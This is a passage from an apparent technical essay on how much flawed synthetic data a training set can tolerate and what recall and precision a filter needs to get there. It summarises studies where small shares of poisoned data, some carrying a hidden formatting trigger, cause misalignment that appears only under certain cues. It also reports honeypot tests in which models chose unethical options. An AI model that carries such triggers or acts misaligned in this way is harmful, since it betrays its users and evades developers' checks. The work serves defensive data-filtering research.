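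Answers from one model also can't show how much models trained on the same mixture differ from one another. Collecting 440 answers from one model is closer to measuring one animal 440 times than to measuring 440 animals. The confidence interval around a tolerated share should therefore come from repeated training runs, but most of the experiments behind these curves have only a few runs at each dose.

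### The same models under different prompts

The limit applies to bad responses to a chosen set of prompts, and that choice can change the curve completely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes in which every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. The dangerous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of each set. The researchers then asked the models each of eight standard misalignment questions both in its ordinary form and in a version about fish or the sea.

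At the 20% dose, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three ordinary questions that the researchers singled out. It gave misaligned answers in 8.7% of cases when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. The researchers call this pattern conditional misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the flawed training data. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes can give harmful advice on other subjects when the prompt mentions the sea.

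The more detailed results show GPT-4.1 misbehaving on several ordinary questions at 10%, although the main results report zero misalignment on generic prompts at every dose. At 30%, the misalignment was spreading beyond sea-themed prompts. A curve for GPT-4o alone would not have shown this difference between two models from the same company.

The insecure-code mixtures show that a tolerated share depends on the prompts used to measure it. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every dose up to 90%. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string inside a template, the rate was already 22.3% at a 20% dose and rose only to 25.0% at 90%. With a limit of 0.5%, the ordinary questions would allow a share of at least 90%. Under the coding prompt, a straight line from zero to the 20% dose would allow about 0.45%, two hundred times less. Even that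 may be too high, since the curve had nearly levelled off by 20% and may have risen steeply at lower doses.

Smaller doses can also cause misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 flawed ones, about 2.9% of the total. The flawed examples had answers that matched details of Hitler's life, and all carried the same unusual formatting instruction. With that instruction in the prompt, the models gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions, and without it they showed no unusual behaviour. Drawing the line in the same way, with a limit of 0.1% on misaligned answers, gives a tolerated share of less than 0.03%. This was an extreme case, because the model saw each example seven times and the cue appeared in every flawed example and no others.

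A developer can average over expected use instead of testing each context separately. If a tenth of a model's users send prompts that resemble the coding template, and the model misbehaves in 22% of those cases, the overall rate is 2.2%, still far above a limit of 0.1%. For a rare cue, the average could look acceptable even though the people who used the cue would be exposed to the full rate.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what the flawed data looked like is unlikely to guess the cues. A developer who filters data can draw test prompts from the topics and formats of the rejected examples, which show what many of the flaws look like. But the rejected examples don't include the kinds of flaw the filter misses, which are the ones most likely to have reached the model.

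### The same responses under different judges

The curve also depends on which judge scores the test responses. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* compares three language models as judges of the same 400 responses, which came from a released model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It applies the usual cut-offs for alignment and coherence to all three sets of scores. The last column below gives the tolerated share for each result, assuming a straight line through zero, a limit of 0.1%, and training data that was entirely flawed.

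| Judge | Misaligned responses | Rate | Implied tolerated share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 39 of 396 | 9.85% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% | 20% |

The original researchers reported about 21.5% for this model, with an older version of GPT-4o as the judge. They also scored different responses, so the gap between that figure and 9.85% can't be attributed to the judge alone.

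The author also checked 100 responses by hand, mainly ones that the judges disagreed on or that were close to the cut-offs. By these labels, GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged a response but missed some bad ones, GPT-OSS missed more, and Llama was almost unusable at that cut-off. This suggests the real rate is nearer the top of the table than the bottom. But the labels are one person's reading of one model's responses, and the author doesn't treat them as ground truth.

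Developers can avoid part of the problem by stating the limit as a fraction of the harm that fully flawed data causes and using the same judge to measure both. If the judge finds only half of the bad responses at every dose, the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the judge is worse at spotting mild misconduct, because mild misconduct probably makes up a larger share of a lightly contaminated model's bad responses.

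Some judges also count behaviour that has little to do with misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a student project, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including customer-support conversations and fantasy stories. The standard judge flagged some models for drifting into fiction or replying with database queries when users asked serious questions. When the students described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore this kind of spillover, the measured misalignment rates fell.

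Jan Betley, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, replied that inflated rates matter less when researchers only want to know whether the effect exists, but matter a great deal when they compare how strongly different models show it. A dose-response curve is a comparison of this kind. If spillover from the training topic grows with the flawed share, the curve will rise even if the model's behavior outside that topic doesn't change.

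### Harm that remains at zero dose

Every calculation so far assumed that a model trained on perfectly clean data gives no bad responses. Many models do give some, and no filter can bring the rate below *f*(0), the rate at zero dose. If *f*(0) is above the limit *L*, there is no tolerated share.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured such a floor in image generation. They trained versions of the same model on about 8 million synthetic images, varying the share that depicted nudity, violence, weapons and similar unsafe content. They then generated 10,000 images from each version and scored them with an automatic classifier. Nine in ten of the prompts were designed to elicit unsafe content. The share of unsafe images in the output was 16.6% at a training share of zero, 20.6% at 1.2%, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. If the limit on this test were 15%, a developer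 could remove every unsafe training image that the classifier found and still fail.

To test whether the floor came from unsafe images that the filter had missed, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the clean set using only images that four different classifiers all considered safe. This discarded a further 14.7% of the images, but the floor fell only to 13.6%. With a clean set of real photographs, filtered with the original classifier, the floor rose to 23.1%. They conclude that the model can assemble unsafe pictures from parts that are harmless on their own.

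Missed images may still explain part of the original floor. Most of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the supposedly clean images, and on the measured curve a dose of about that size adds four points. The three-point drop under the stricter filter fits this. "Zero dose" in such an experiment means only that the filter flags none of the remaining images, so the images it misses can raise the measured floor.

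The researchers also replaced the model's text encoder, a separate component that turns the prompt into numbers, with one that its makers had trained to suppress unsafe content. This worked better, lowering the floor to 9.6%. A developer whose limit is below the floor has to look for changes of this kind, because further filtering can't help.

Toxicologists account for background illness by limiting the increase over it. A common measure is extra risk, (*f*(*p*) − *f*(0)) / (1 − *f*(0)), which is the share of otherwise unaffected cases that the dose affects. A developer can instead limit the difference *f*(*p*) − *f*(0), but should then also report the floor, *f*(0), since a small increase over a high floor may still be unacceptable.

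The curve in *No Safe Dose* also shows how far a straight line can go wrong with real data. Suppose the developer allows one extra percentage point of unsafe images above the floor. A line from the 9.6% dose down to zero dose gives a tolerated share of about 1%, yet the measured increase at 1.2% was already four points. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a saturating formula instead:

increase = 10.6 × *p*ⁿ / (*c*ⁿ + *p*ⁿ)

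In this formula, 10.6 points is the greatest possible increase, *c* = 1.2% is the dose that produces half of it, and *n* = 1.16 sets the steepness. The formula gives a one-point increase at a dose of about 0.17%. A straight line from the floor to the result for a model trained at 0.6% gives about 0.2%. Using this lower test dose brings the straight-line estimate close to the fitted curve's, at roughly a fifth of the share that the first line allowed.

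A one-point limit is hard to verify, however. Across five training runs on the filtered data, the average unsafe rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. The exact range is doubtful because the published grid of results repeats its first row as its first column, apparently by mistake. If the range is even roughly right, a developer comparing one clean model with one lightly contaminated model couldn't tell a one-point effect from ordinary variation between runs.

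The floor and the slope both depended on the prompts. For the 10% of prompts that asked for nothing unsafe, the classifier flagged about 1% of images at every dose, which the researchers attribute to noise. Every share they tested would have passed if they had used only such prompts.

Image generators learn differently from language models, so none of these numbers carries over to conversations or documents. Language models have floors too, because filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove whatever the model learned in its original training. In Hu and colleagues' test, the clean control models still had deception rates of about a quarter (Llama) and a fifth (Qwen).

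Later training can raise the floor again. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe, and its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly as large an increase as a 5% dose of unsafe images had caused. They suspect that the extra training made the model better at producing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones. A developer who measures the tolerated share before such a step would need to measure it again afterwards.

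## From base rate and tolerated share to required recall and precision

Once a developer has settled on a tolerated share, the base rate determines how many flaws the filter may miss.

### The odds formula

Call the base rate *b*, the filter's miss rate *m* and its false-positive rate *q*. Of everything the generator wrote, a share *b* × *m* is flawed and gets through the filter, and a share (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*) is sound and gets through. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a flaw in the filtered data, meaning the number of flawed examples for each sound one. If *r* is the residual share, then

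*r* / (1 − *r*) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*m* / (1 − *q*)]

The odds of flawed to sound texts after filtering equal the odds before filtering, times the miss rate divided by one minus the false-positive rate. In the example of 10,000 texts, 500 of them flawed, the odds start at 1 to 19. A miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5% multiply them by 0.10 / 0.95, which gives about 1 to 180. That matches the count of 50 flawed and 9,025 sound texts in the filtered set.

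Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive the same relation for a classifier meant to keep machine-written text out of a training set of human writing. They also give the expected size of the filtered set as a fraction of the original, which in the notation here is (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) + *b* × *m*. A classifier that rejects half the data at random leaves its make-up unchanged.

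The false-positive rate appears in the formula because discarding sound examples raises the flawed share of the data that remain. The effect is small at ordinary rates but becomes serious when a filter rejects much of the sound data. At a fixed miss rate, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% nearly doubles the residual share.

### The largest allowed miss rate

Put the tolerated share *t* in place of *r* and solve for *m*:

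largest *m* = (1 − *q*) × [*t* / (1 − *t*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

The required recall is one minus the largest miss rate. Suppose the base rate and the false-positive rate are both 5%. With a tolerated share of 10%, the formula gives a miss rate of about 200%, which means that no filter is needed, because the base rate is already below the tolerated share. With a tolerated share of 0.5%, the largest miss rate is 9.1% and the required recall is 90.9%. With 0.1%, they are 1.8% and 98.2%.

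The table repeats the calculation for three base rates, with the false-positive rate held at 5%.

| Base rate | Tolerated share 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | no filter | no filter | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| 5% | no filter | 81.8% | 90.9% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 57.8% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.6% |

When the base rate and the tolerated share are both small, the highest acceptable miss rate is roughly the tolerated share divided by the base rate. A developer who wants to reduce flaws to a fiftieth of their original number can miss about one in fifty. Steep dose-response curves lead to small tolerated shares, which require much higher recall. For example, the 0.02% share derived from a curve that flattens early would require a recall of 99.6% even at a base rate of 5%.

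A recent experiment illustrates how such a limit arises in alignment data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the worked examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

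If a developer would accept a fall of ten points, a straight line between zero and the 2% dose puts the tolerated share at about 0.26%. The filter then needs a recall of about 95% at a base rate of 5%, and 99% at a base rate of 20%. The true curve could be steeper than a straight line below 2%, which would raise both figures. But the rest of the fine-tuning data did not indicate which motive mattered, so nothing in it counteracted the 164 examples. A real alignment set contains many sound examples that contradict the flawed ones, so it probably tolerates a larger share of flawed examples. In a variant with 10% charter examples and 10% profit examples among ambiguous ones, both motives weakened.

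### Precision and the cost of replacements

Precision doesn't determine how clean the filtered data is. In the table's column for 0.1%, the three filters leave the same residual share, but their precision is 15% at a base rate of 1%, 51% at 5% and 83% at 20%. Each filter removes 5% of the sound examples, and these make up less of what it removes as the base rate rises. A filter that removed only one flawed example would have a precision of 100% and leave all the other flaws in place.

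So the filter that meets the 0.1% limit at a 5% base rate discards almost as many sound examples as flawed ones. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what replacements cost. With that filter, the developer has to generate about 1.11 examples for each one kept, compared with 1.05 for a perfect filter, so the false positives raise generation costs by about 5%.

A budget can be turned into a precision target. If the developer can afford to generate *G* examples for every one kept, the filter may remove at most a share 1 − 1/*G* of the output. Of that, *b* times the recall is flawed, so

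lowest acceptable precision = (*b* × recall) / (1 − 1/*G*)

At a base rate of 5% and a tolerated share of 0.1%, a budget of 1.1 generated examples per example kept requires a precision of about 54%, slightly more than the filter above achieves. A budget of 1.25 requires a precision of only about 25%, so the filter could reject roughly one in six sound examples.

Published pipelines run with much heavier losses than these. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) keeps a question about a document only if a model can answer it with the document and mostly fails without it. This check rejects 32.5% of generated samples. The pipeline then gives the generator the reason for the rejection, requests a new question on the same document, and discards the sample if the second attempt also fails. If replacements failed as often as first attempts and the generator could keep trying, each accepted sample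 would take about one and a half attempts. The real number could be higher, since a document that led to one failed question may lead to another.

For small datasets, the extra text a developer must generate to replace discarded conversations hardly matters. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment on their honeypot tests to about 1% with only 3 million tokens of advice conversations. To keep that many tokens while discarding nine in ten conversations, a developer would need to generate 30 million tokens of final text, the same amount as in their first set of honeypot transcripts. Each conversation also goes through several drafts, so the true total is higher, but not by enough to make precision a pressing concern.

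### Moving the threshold

Most judges score each example, and the developer sets the minimum score for keeping one. *FineInstructions* (2026), for example, uses a small judge model to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 and keeps those rated 4 or 5. Raising the threshold catches more flawed examples but also discards more sound ones.

A hypothetical judge scores the same 10,000 texts, 500 of them flawed, on the same scale. Of the flawed texts, 80 score 3 or more, 30 score 4 or more and 9 score 5. Of the 9,500 sound texts, 9,385 score 3 or more, 9,025 score 4 or more and 7,125 score 5.

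| Scores kept | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Residual share | Texts kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 and above | 84.0% | 1.2% | 79% | 0.85% | 9,465 |
| 4 and above | 94.0% | 5.0% | 50% | 0.33% | 9,055 |
| 5 only | 98.2% | 25.0% | 17% | 0.13% | 7,134 |

The strictest setting reaches a recall of 98.2%, but the share of flawed text still exceeds the 0.1% limit. This setting removes so much sound text that the nine remaining flaws make up a larger share of what is left. A recall target therefore needs to be paired with the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

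The average precision in the table also doesn't show how many sound texts each step loses for every flawed text it catches. Moving the threshold from 3 to 4 catches 50 more flawed texts and loses 360 sound ones, about seven for each flawed text. Moving it from 4 to 5 catches 21 more and loses 1,900, about ninety for each. That last step is worthwhile only if one flawed text in the training data does more harm than losing ninety sound ones. The developer can set the threshold by comparing those two harms directly. If a flawed text does fifty times as much harm as losing a sound one, the filter should remove any text with more than about a 2% chance of being flawed.

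Whatever the threshold, a filter's miss rate and false-positive rate can't add up to less than the overlap between the distributions of flawed and sound texts. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite this statistical result for their classifier, but it holds for any two kinds of text. A recall of 98.2% with a false-positive rate of 5% gives a sum of 6.8%, so it is possible only if the overlap is at most 6.8%. If people disagree about whether a certain kind of answer breaks a rule, near-identical texts will be given both labels, and a better judge can't separate them.

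### Losing hard but sound examples

A judge is most likely to wrongly reject a sound example when it is close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, as when an assistant helps with part of a dangerous-sounding request for a good reason. If easier examples replace the rejected ones, the dataset keeps its size but loses cases that teach where the line is.

*GR-SAP* (2026), which generates safety data to protect a model during later fine-tuning, found evidence that discarding flagged examples can lose useful data. It used a guardrail model, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, to find unsafe responses. Rewriting those responses and keeping them made the final model safer than discarding them did. The researchers think the rewritten examples helped because they sit at critical safety boundaries. The filter was right to flag these examples because their responses were flawed.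 But discarding an example also discards its prompt, which may be the valuable part even when the response is bad.

Kutasov and colleagues saw an even larger effect from rewriting. Misalignment was 19% without the final rewrite of the answers in their advice conversations, and about 1% with it. Filtering alone helped much less. Training on honeypot transcripts that a judge had checked reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, although the assistant declined the unethical option in every transcript. Training on answers that also gave reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%. A filter that mistakenly removed some of these answers could do more harm than leaving in the few flawed ones it would catch.

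The evidence from other kinds of data is more reassuring. *An Empirical Study of Validating Synthetic Data for Formula Generation* (2024) used language models to check synthetic descriptions of spreadsheet-style formulas before fine-tuning. The checks left a smaller set with simpler formulas, yet models trained on it generally did better than models trained on everything. They could still solve harder problems and use some functions that the checks had removed. However, formulas have a right answer, and the models probably knew those functions from their original training. They are less likely to have already learned a company's particular rules for its assistant.

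Some developers instead filter out easy examples to keep hard ones. *pdfQA* (2026) first removed 20.4% of its synthetic questions for poor quality, most of them for failing a check on formality. It then removed 67.5% of the rest because a small model could answer them fully from the document. It therefore had to generate nearly four questions for each one it kept. In safety data, easy examples can do harm. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that careless generation produces harmless prompts where dangerous ones were intended, and that training on them teaches a model to refuse too much.

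### Published flaw rates

The calculation needs a base rate, but few published ones apply directly to alignment data. Most audits count wrong answers, ill-posed tasks or factual errors in data meant to teach skills.

In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 wrote about 52,000 instructions and then carried them out. In a sample, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) turned web text into questions and answers, and human evaluators judged 70% of the answers accurate. *X-Coder* (2026) audited synthetic programming tasks and their model solutions, and *Agent-R²* (2026) audited office-style tasks that a generator had written to match a described workflow.

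*UltraFeedback* (2023) tested preference pairs by having students compare the same answers GPT-4 had compared. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) ran a guard model over a million synthetic instructions. For documents, *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) ran automated fact-checkers on 10,000 samples, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the results separately for two versions of the generator. The larger version was trained on more real text.

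| Source | Flaw counted | Sample | Who judged | Share flawed |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| *Self-Instruct* | Invalid task, input or answer | 200 | One of the researchers | 46% |
| *X-Coder* | Wrong model solution | 150 | People, by hand | 12.7% |
| *Agent-R²* | Task fits its workflow only in part | 100 | People, by hand | 14% |
| *UltraFeedback* | GPT-4's choice differs from the majority | 400 pairs | Three students per pair | 31.4% |
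| *From Real to Synthetic* | Possible safety risk | 1 million | Guard model | 4.3% |
| *Continually self-improving AI*, smaller version | Factual error | 10,000 | Fact-checking tools | 15.1% |
| *Continually self-improving AI*, larger version | Factual error | 10,000 | Fact-checking tools | 8.7% |
| *From Procedures to Permissions* | Any failure in an agent's run | 4,413 | Language-model judge | 34.9% |

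Two of these rates are closer to residual shares than to base rates. *Agent-R²* sampled only examples that its filter had kept, and the data from GPT-3 had already passed simple rules on length, keywords and similarity. Working back to the base rate requires knowing the filter's recall.

The figure for preference pairs also overstates the number of wrong labels. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another about as often. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from taste or ties, which no filter could remove. Still, the figure is close to the 27% of labels that people rejected in the customer-service pairs of Chang, Mao and Qi.

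The fact-checking tools also flagged errors in 1.8% of real documents. Some of these were presumably true errors and others false positives, but either way the tools' figures for synthetic text probably include a similar background rate.

Published figures for alignment documents are harder to find. Kutasov and colleagues don't report how many documents their scoring stage rejected. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used synthetic stories and articles that others had produced about AI systems, 230,000 in which the AI makes aligned choices and 230,000 in which it makes misaligned ones. The post doesn't report how many documents were in the wrong set. It does report that models trained on the misaligned documents sometimes scored better on alignment tests than those trained on the aligned ones. If that result holds up, developers can't assume that a document about a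 misbehaving AI is a flaw, and they would need to settle that question before estimating the base rate for documents.

### What one average hides

The rate for a whole dataset is an average over topics, prompts and generators whose rates can differ by an order of magnitude. In *From Real to Synthetic*, specialised advice accounted for 3.60 of the 4.32 percentage points, and no other category exceeded 0.2%. The researchers thought users should read this advice with care but did not consider it directly harmful, so the concentration depends on what the guard model counts as harmful. In *Under the Surface* (2024), people annotated 800 synthetic instructions, 200 from each of four datasets, and found more errors in closed questions, which have a specific factual answer, than in open ones.

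A single fault can also account for most flaws. In *X-Coder*, 94% of the wrong test results came from tasks that didn't specify their input and output, which produced tests with an empty expected answer. A simple rule now rejects these. It should cut the share of wrong test results from 12.7% to under 1%, although that estimate is based on about one remaining error in the audit's sample of 150.

The base rate of flaws depends on the prompts, because some invite misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the honeypot tests before Kutasov and colleagues trained it further. If it had written the honeypot transcripts and misbehaved as often in them, more than a fifth would have been flawed before filtering, probably a far larger share than in ordinary conversations. The rate also depends on the generator. The same team drafted its advice conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the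 more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to train away. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* notes that a generator's output reflects its own alignment and not the target policy. A developer should therefore expect more flaws wherever its rules differ from those that shaped the generator.

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 examples come from ordinary topics with a base rate of 2%, and 1,000 come from one hard category with a base rate of 32%. The average base rate is 5%, as in the worked case. After a filter with a recall of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups, flawed examples make up 0.1% of the whole set. But their share is 0.04% in the ordinary topics and about 0.9% in the hard category, nine times the limit. If the model learns how to behave in that category mostly from examples in it, as the cases of conditional misalignment suggest it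 might, the filter needs a recall of 99.8% there.

The filter may also do worse on the hard topic. If it catches only 90% of the flaws there and 98.2% elsewhere, its overall recall is 93% and the residual share across the whole set is 0.39%. On the hard topic, 4.7% of the surviving examples are flawed. A developer who tested the filter only on ordinary topics would expect the limit to hold.

Filtering also reduces the hard category's share of the data, from 10% to about 7% even if the judge's error rates are the same in every category, because more of the hard category was already flawed. If the judge wrongly rejects 30% of the sound examples there, the share falls to about 5%. Generating replacements from the same mixture of prompts won't restore the balance, so the developer has to generate extra examples for that category, which will be flawed at its higher base rate.

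### When the base rate is wrong

A developer who believes the base rate is 5% and tolerates a residual share of 0.1% will choose a filter with 98.2% recall. If the true base rate is 20%, that filter leaves a residual share of about 0.47%, nearly five times the limit. Meeting the limit would take 99.6% recall, which means missing at most about 4 in every thousand flawed examples instead of 18. The allowed miss rate falls by more than a factor of four because the formula uses odds, which rise from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4. If the true base rate is instead a quarter of what the developer believed, 92.5% recall would be enough, and the stricter filter discards sound examples unnecessarily.

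Errors of this size are easy to make. *SHELF* (2026), a collection of synthetic documents for testing library classification, screened for documents that gave away their own catalogue label. The first version of the check flagged 15 to 20% of them, mostly by mistake, because it counted any ordinary phrase that matched a label. A narrower version flagged 2.48%, and less than 0.5% of a newer corpus. Using the first figure as the base rate would have overstated it by a factor of six to eight. The lower rate in the newer corpus also means that a rate measured for one batch can't be assumed for the next.

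Different judges can disagree even more about identical data. Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over the same 7.94 million training images and got unsafe shares of 1.21%, 1.72%, 2.43% and 12.76%. With a tolerated share of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the required recall is about 92% at the lowest figure and more than 99% at the highest. The classifiers define unsafe content differently, so all four figures could be correct. But the developer has to choose one definition and use it for the base rate, the recall and the tolerated share.

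The choice matters as much for text. For the agent runs in *From Procedures to Permissions*, a developer who counts only file violations needs recall of about 97% to reach 0.1%, while one who counts every failure needs 99.8%.

A judge's own flags give a biased estimate unless the developer corrects for its errors. The flagged share *a* consists of caught flaws and false alarms, *a* = *b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × *q*, and solving for the base rate gives

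*b* = (*a* − *q*) / (recall − *q*)

The filter in the opening example flagged 9.25% of texts. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate *q* of 5%, the formula returns the true base rate of 5%. The estimate is very sensitive to *q* because most flags are false alarms when flaws are rare. If the developer believes *q* is 8%, the estimated base rate is 1.5%; if 2%, it is 8.2%.

Agreement between judges doesn't help much either. *Social Priors* (2026) used one language model to check 53,760 synthetic documents and a second, from another company, to check 500 of them. The two agreed 98.4% of the time on whether a document leaked information it should have withheld, which leaves eight disagreements, or 1.6%. When the true rate is near zero, eight disputed documents can outnumber all the undisputed flaws. Kappa, a common measure that corrects agreement for chance, couldn't be computed meaningfully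 for the same reason. A developer with a limit of 0.1% would have to find out what was in those eight documents.

The error rate that people find in synthetic documents can differ from the rate the generator was meant to produce. *DeepStress* (2026) generated true and false documents to test search agents. Three annotators nearly always agreed that the false documents were false, but they also tended to judge the intended true ones false. A developer who counted only the intended errors would have missed many others.

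Reading a random sample by hand avoids the judge's errors, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 5 examples in 100 are flawed, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. For a tolerated share of 0.1%, the required recall would then be between 95% and 99%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 examples, several times the largest hand audit in the table. Only about 180 of them would come from a category that makes up a tenth of the data, so the developer has to sample hard categories separately.

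A cautious developer can plan for the top of the range, but the judge may not reach the required recall at any threshold. A base rate of 11% requires a recall above 99%, and the hypothetical judge above reached only 98.2% even when it rejected everything but perfect scores.

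## What experiments found when they varied the filter's errors

The odds formula calculates the residual share from a filter's error rates, and a dose-response curve relates that share to harm. Some researchers have tested both steps together by deliberately making a filter worse or stricter and training models on the data it let through. If the formula is right, the residual share should rise almost in proportion to the miss rate, and false positives should matter little until the filter discards a large part of the sound data.

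In most of these experiments, the goal was to keep a subject or a language out of a model. The text to be excluded, such as a page about medicine or a story in Spanish, was unwanted only because of its subject or language. Only one study, on a method called stratified inoculation prompting, varied the errors of a filter for examples of bad behaviour.

### Letting more unwanted text through

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without harming their biology or general knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A small classifier scored each token in a corpus of educational web pages, and training either skipped the flagged tokens or replaced them with a blank marker.

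The experiments measured the filter's effect as a compute slowdown. If a model trained on filtered data predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a thousandth of the computing power, the filter has caused a thousandfold slowdown. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing flagged tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, while removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

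They then flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, so that some medical tokens passed as harmless and some harmless ones were lost. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The slowdown shrank along a power law as the error rate rose, which means that going from 1% to 2% error divides the slowdown by the same factor as going from 20% to 40%. One extra percentage point of error therefore reduces the slowdown most when the filter is nearly perfect.

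The odds formula suggests a simple reason. Suppose a model's grasp of medicine depends only on how much medical text it has seen. A filter that misses 1% of that text then slows learning about a hundredfold. If it misses 2%, the slowdown is about fiftyfold, so one extra percentage point halves the protection. Going from 50% to 51% changes the slowdown very little.

The real classifier did far better than this account would suggest. It labelled about 11% of tokens wrongly, which would imply a slowdown of roughly ninefold if it missed medical tokens at that rate. Some of those apparent errors may be correct labels, because the reference labels came from an automated method and were noisy. The classifier also probably missed mostly borderline tokens, which teach little medicine. Random flips let through obvious medical terms as often as borderline ones, so part of the steep early loss may come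 from which tokens were mislabelled rather than how many.

The test also started from that 11% error rate, and flipping a tenth of the labels raises it to about 19%. The experiment therefore can't show directly what happens at the 1 or 2% miss rates needed when the tolerated share is small.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, knew which text was unwanted, so they could set the filter's miss rate exactly. They mixed short, simple English stories from the TinyStories dataset with Spanish translations, let a chosen percentage of the Spanish past the filter, and tried to train a 64-million-parameter model that knew only English. With plain filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small percentage got through.

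They report that 20% of the Spanish text was 144 million tokens, so the base rate of Spanish was about 60% of the corpus's 1.2 billion tokens. By the odds formula, a filter that misses 1% of the Spanish leaves a residual share of about 1.5%, and one that misses 20% leaves about 23%. The residual share can exceed the miss rate when the base rate is this high.

### Accepting false alarms to miss less

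A developer who can't improve a classifier can still make its threshold stricter. Rathi and Radford tested this by using the same classifier to remove different proportions of tokens from models' training data. The goal was a model that performed poorly on medicine and well on other subjects. Aggressive filtering brought models closer to that goal if they were large enough. It removed nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a larger model could learn the other subjects from what remained. At any given size, aggressive filtering made models worse at everything.

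Aggressive filtering should also suit synthetic alignment data fairly well. By the odds formula, a stricter threshold that cut the miss rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the flawed share to roughly a fifth of its previous level, even if it raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 50%. Rathi and Radford needed larger models because their supply of training text was fixed, but a developer with a generator can replace discarded examples.

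Stricter filtering doesn't always remove much more of what the developer wants gone. Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, aiming to leave out biology. One filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier placed under biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's performance, so a high figure means the filtered model learned little about the subject. It also covers gradient masking, a training method Shilov and colleagues developed to limit the effect of missed text.

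| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures are gains, because the filtered models used the same training budget on more general text. The stricter filter barely reduced knowledge of biology further, but it greatly reduced knowledge of the related subjects. A developer who deletes every conversation near a sensitive topic to catch a few more flaws could similarly weaken the model in the cases where it most needs good examples.

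O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and at a larger scale. They wanted models to lack biology knowledge that could bear on making bioweapons. The first stage of their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list. In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents selects which flagged documents to discard. Together, the two stages used less than 1% as much computation as training.

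The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. They filtered the general text with the list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents. For the later material, they compared the list alone, which removed 9.36%, with the list followed by the classifier, which removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the list caught.

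The filtered models scored at about chance when they judged each possible answer to a biothreat question separately, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the forbidden material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it.

Shilov and colleagues put this filter's precision at 44% and its recall at 98%. If those figures held for the general text, about 3.8% of documents were hazardous, the false-positive rate was about 5%, and the residual share was about 0.08%. These estimates are rough because precision changes with the base rate and the figures may come from a test set with a different mix. O'Brien and colleagues did not vary the recall, so their success doesn't show that 98% was necessary, and a filter with 90% recall might have done nearly as well or much worse.

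### Training so that missed text matters less

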